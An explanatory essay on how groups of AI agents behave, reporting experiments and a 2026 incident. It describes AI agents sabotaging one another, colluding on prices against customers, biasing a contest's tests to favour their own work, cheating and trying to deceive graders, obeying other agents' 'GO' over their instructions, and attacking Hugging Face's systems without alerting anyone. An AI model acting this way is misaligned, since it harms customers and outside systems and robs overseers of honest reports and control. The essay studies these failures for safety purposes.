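| 5 | 0.37 | 1.84 | +0.04 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 1.81 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 1.35 | −0.13 |
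| 20 | 0.02 | 0.37 | −0.06 |

The programs' total gain from the server is highest when five use it. A sixth gains 0.30 by joining but reduces the other five's combined gain by 0.33, so the total falls. If a program gains nothing by staying away, it always has a reason to join, however crowded the server is. With 20 users, the total is a fifth of what it is with five.

Wolpert and Tumer's remedy is to reward each user with the change it makes to the total:

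reward = total with the user − total without the user

The sixth user now loses 0.03 by joining, so it stays away, while each of the first five earns 0.04 and stays. The conflict disappears because a user can't change what the total would be in its absence. Any choice that raises the user's reward therefore raises the total by the same amount.

The five rewards add up to only 0.21 while the group gains 1.84, but rewards used in training don't have to add up to the group's gain.

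A designer could also reward every member with the whole total. This removes the conflict too, but makes it hard for members to learn in a large system. Suppose there are 100 such servers, and the total on each varies independently by about 0.1. The grand total then varies by about 1, which hides the loss of 0.03 that one user causes by joining a full server. Subtracting what the grand total would have been without that user cancels the variation on the other 99 servers.

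This method requires the designer to measure the total and work out what it would have been without each member. For the server, the formula and the number of users are enough to do this. For a team of agents writing software, someone would have to repeat the project without one of them, or estimate the result.

The method also considers one member's choice at a time, so a group can get stuck if an improvement requires two members to change together. Most importantly, the total has to measure what people want. If it counts only the sellers' profits, the best-trained sellers will act as a cartel.

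### A flooded queue and a cartel

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments on groups of the company's Claude models. In one, which resembles the crowded server, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other means of coordinating. To get their own jobs through, they set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

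No agent needed a harmful goal for this to happen. Language-model agents at work follow instructions and do not collect a reward for each request, so an operator could not solve the problem by changing the rewards. Limiting requests would be more practical. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on good practice, but warns that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and willingness to cooperate.

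In another experiment, between three and eight agents sold the same product, which each bought wholesale for 10. Each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. In the standard economic model, buyers choose the cheapest seller. If five sellers charge 14 and split 100 customers equally, each earns 80. One that cuts its price to 13 wins all 100 customers and earns 300, until the others cut theirs. Competition should therefore push the price down towards 10.

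When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion, since fierce competition also brings prices together, but the private agreements are much clearer evidence. In those agreements, as with the German petrol stations, the agents coordinated well and the harm fell on customers.

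Copies of one model are especially prone to this kind of joint behaviour because they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. When 30 agents started work on a game together, 18 gave their code branches the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying a partner but all do better by cooperating, the agents all chose the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same moment. The decision-theory argument reported by Hammond and colleagues predicts instead that near-copies will cooperate. Anthropic expects agents with different makers and histories to behave less uniformly.

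### Three agents and one program

In one experiment, Anthropic asked three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language. The program ran on a shared machine, and none of the agents knew at first that the others existed. The team watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times with each model.

Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents stopped one another's programs, disabled accounts and disguised harmful code as another agent's work. The team sorted the outcomes into four kinds: one agent locked out the rest, all but one gave up, all three agreed to a truce, or the conflict never ended. Most runs with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

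More capable agents did not simply show more restraint. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, an agent won by force and then reversed what it had done. A capable agent can lock out its rivals before anyone discovers that the conflict is a misunderstanding.

Even a truce could leave users without what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to find the best-performing version of the program. The agent writing the Rust version looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour its own work, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. In many other truces, the agents served users better by cleaning up the damage, explaining the conflict and asking a person to decide.

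It is debatable whether these agents were well-behaved. Each had a legitimate task, and the people who assigned the tasks had created the conflict, but each agent chose sabotage when it could have stopped and asked. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that fully aligned agents form harmful groups, but strong evidence that a test of one agent can miss a serious fault, because an agent working alone would have had nobody to sabotage.

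### Trusting too much and too little

Anthropic also tested whether agents can tell whom to believe. A listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable. But the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict what honest scouts said. At higher lying rates, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

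A second test required the opposite skill. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts that, when combined, favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because their discussions kept returning to the misleading shared facts. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

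Making agents more sceptical would help in the test with the liar but could hurt in the test with private facts, where the group has to believe a member who contradicts everyone else. Anthropic points out that human institutions handle this by making trust conditional. A court, for example, gives less weight to a witness with something to gain but protects a lone witness. Agents that meet for one task usually have no reputation to lose and no record of one another's past honesty.

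### Forty-five agents, with and without shared work

In a more successful trial, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws. Each agent had its own computer, and all of them had the same instructions and shared a forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, other agents worked alone on parts of the code the researchers assigned them.

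| Mythos Preview agents | Flaws found | Tokens used | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating group | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Separate agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

A coordinating group of Opus 4.8 agents found 41 flaws in all. The group looks three times as efficient as separate agents, but the separate agents had to keep to the core code, and about half the flaws the group found were outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws, and the group missed nine that the separate agents caught.

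The group could choose where to look for flaws, and its members built tools and specialised. Their teamwork was also easy, because an agent that missed a flaw didn't spoil anyone else's search. Building a program together is harder. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Some groups organised themselves, some had set roles, and some took orders from an agent acting as chief executive. The games were all bad, and how the agents were organised made little difference.

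The models differed in how they shared the work. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes to the shared code and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but both groups merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on the same files and merged most of their changes. An operator who saw only the merge rate could have mistaken agents that avoided one another for agents that worked well together.

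### How one error becomes twenty

When agents do rely on one another's work, one mistake can cause others. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, define k as the average number of further errors that each error triggers. One original error leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on. If k is below 1, the total is:

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

| k | Total errors from one original | Total if a check halves k |
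|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.0 |

If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and errors spread until no more agents can be misled or someone intervenes.

Suppose ten agents read each result, and a wrong result has an 8% chance of misleading each reader. Then k is 0.8, and an error leads to five errors in total. With 12 readers, k is 0.96 and the total is 25. With 13, k is above 1. A group can therefore work well for months and then become unstable when it grows slightly, even though every agent is as careful as before. But the last column of the table shows that an imperfect check can prevent most of the damage when k is close to 1.

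A low average can also obscure a rare failure of the whole group. Suppose 1,000 copies of one model read each shared note, and one wrong note in 2,000 misleads all of them while the rest mislead none. Then k is only 0.5, but any error that spreads reaches every copy.

Telukunta and colleagues imagine a group of agents that handles a company's computer problems. One agent mistakes a harmless login for a sign of a stolen account and records the account as stolen in a shared store. Other agents rely on the record and lock accounts, and staff receive thousands of alerts that each look plausible. To keep k below 1, the paper recommends labelling the source of every shared record, dividing agents into isolated groups and using different models for critical work. It also assesses 22 tools for managing agents and finds none that fully covers the risks of agents interacting. Measuring k in a working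 group would require tracing each error to its cause, which investigators find difficult even with complete records.

### The message board of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test would be graded. The most detailed account of how the agents organised themselves is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked on it with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

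OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had started, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

The group began without any central direction but developed some within a day. About ten hours after the board began, its founder passed its notes to a newcomer that had the same task and far more computing budget left. The newcomer decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments. Its share of all assignments on the board was roughly 20% at first and fell to about 5% two days later as other coordinators became active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to the newcomer. Ngo had warned about an overseer that directs the other services, and here the agents created several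 such overseers without anyone designing the role.

The agents also developed rules. A task could have an owner, and agents could call for a hold or a veto. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. Another agent looked up how long a colleague had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules did not always work. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a riskier plan. Agents seem to have invented personal mailboxes twice independently, about five hours apart, before others copied the idea.

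Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. Coordinators assigned recruiters to find agents that were nearly out of budget and persuade them to run experiments that could end their work. One agent agreed, tried to postpone the experiment by two hours, and then seems to have given in when another agent pressed it to keep its promise. It had reasoned, "We should obey collective." The investigators noticed no agents trying to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

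Much of this effort rested on a mistake. Many agents had obtained the correct answer to their task by cheating, but believed that the grader would also check how they got it. They had read this in the test's public documentation, which was accurate for the public version, but OpenAI's version had no such check. These agents could have submitted their answers and passed, but hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader. Any agent that read the documentation could have made this mistake independently, unlike in a chain of errors where each agent misleads the next. Newcomers then got the belief from the board, along with assignments based on it.

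About 700 agents joined the attack. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did. On 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same time for unknown reasons, including all 11 that the investigators' software had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators, and activity fell sharply. Because so many ordinary members stopped too, the drop does not show whether removing only the coordinators would have been enough.

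The investigators acknowledge that they had only six days at OpenAI's offices and that OpenAI restricted the inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, although agents had used similar boards since May. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report. The records of about 1,300 agents were far too long for three people to read, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. One instance of the model overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The number of messages is much more certain than the accounts of the agents' goals.

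### The group or its members

One agent explained its decision to take part: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its two reasons match two rival explanations of the incident. One is that the model and its tasks were already faulty and the group only made the results worse. The other is that the group drew its members into behaviour they would otherwise have avoided.

The evidence for earlier faults is strong. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and training then reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. OpenAI believes this habit came from training in which agents were supposed to work together.

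The difficulty of the tasks made things worse. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks were impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An agent that could solve its task had little reason to look for help. Many agents discovered the board while already looking for a way to cheat, which also suggests that the hard tasks led them to it.

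The agents' stated motives also suggest that the group was not their main reason for joining. METR's AI readers examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and could list several motives for each.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
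| Helping other agents | 21 |

The team did not have time to check these labels carefully. The labels are also based on what agents wrote, and an agent may not mention that a plan already under way influenced it.

*How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the models' behavior to their narrow conviction that only success mattered to their grader. This explains the cheating well but the self-sacrifice less well, because an agent concerned only with its own grade should not give up its own chance of a good grade to help others. However, several of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

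Individual cases show the group's influence most clearly. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. METR thinks the group also made progress that a similarly capable agent working alone would probably not have made, even over a long run. Some experiments were possible only because one agent could sacrifice its run and leave the results for others.

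The evidence suggests that the two explanations cover different parts of the incident. Faults in the model and the tasks gave agents a reason to cheat, and the group gave them better means, new recruits and, in some cases, an excuse. The incident is poor evidence that well-behaved agents form badly behaved groups, because these agents were not well behaved to begin with. It is much better evidence that a group can turn a fault in one model into a larger attack than a single agent would probably manage.

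It also shows a limit of designing rewards for cooperation. Wolpert and Tumer's method gets each member to work toward the group's total, but many of these agents were already serving the group, and the problem was the group's goal.

A direct test would run the same model on solvable and impossible tasks, each with and without a message board. The group would matter less than it seems if isolated agents with impossible tasks attacked outside systems almost as often as connected ones, and more if connected agents with solvable tasks also joined attacks. METR could not run such a test because OpenAI had locked the main model away after the incident. In a later test, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. An agent's behaviour can therefore depend heavily on its working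 conditions, even before other agents are involved.

OpenAI's planned training addresses both explanations. It will reward agents for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, which should help even an agent working alone. It will also teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. This will be harder to get right, because an agent that distrusts others too readily may also ignore one that tells it to stop.
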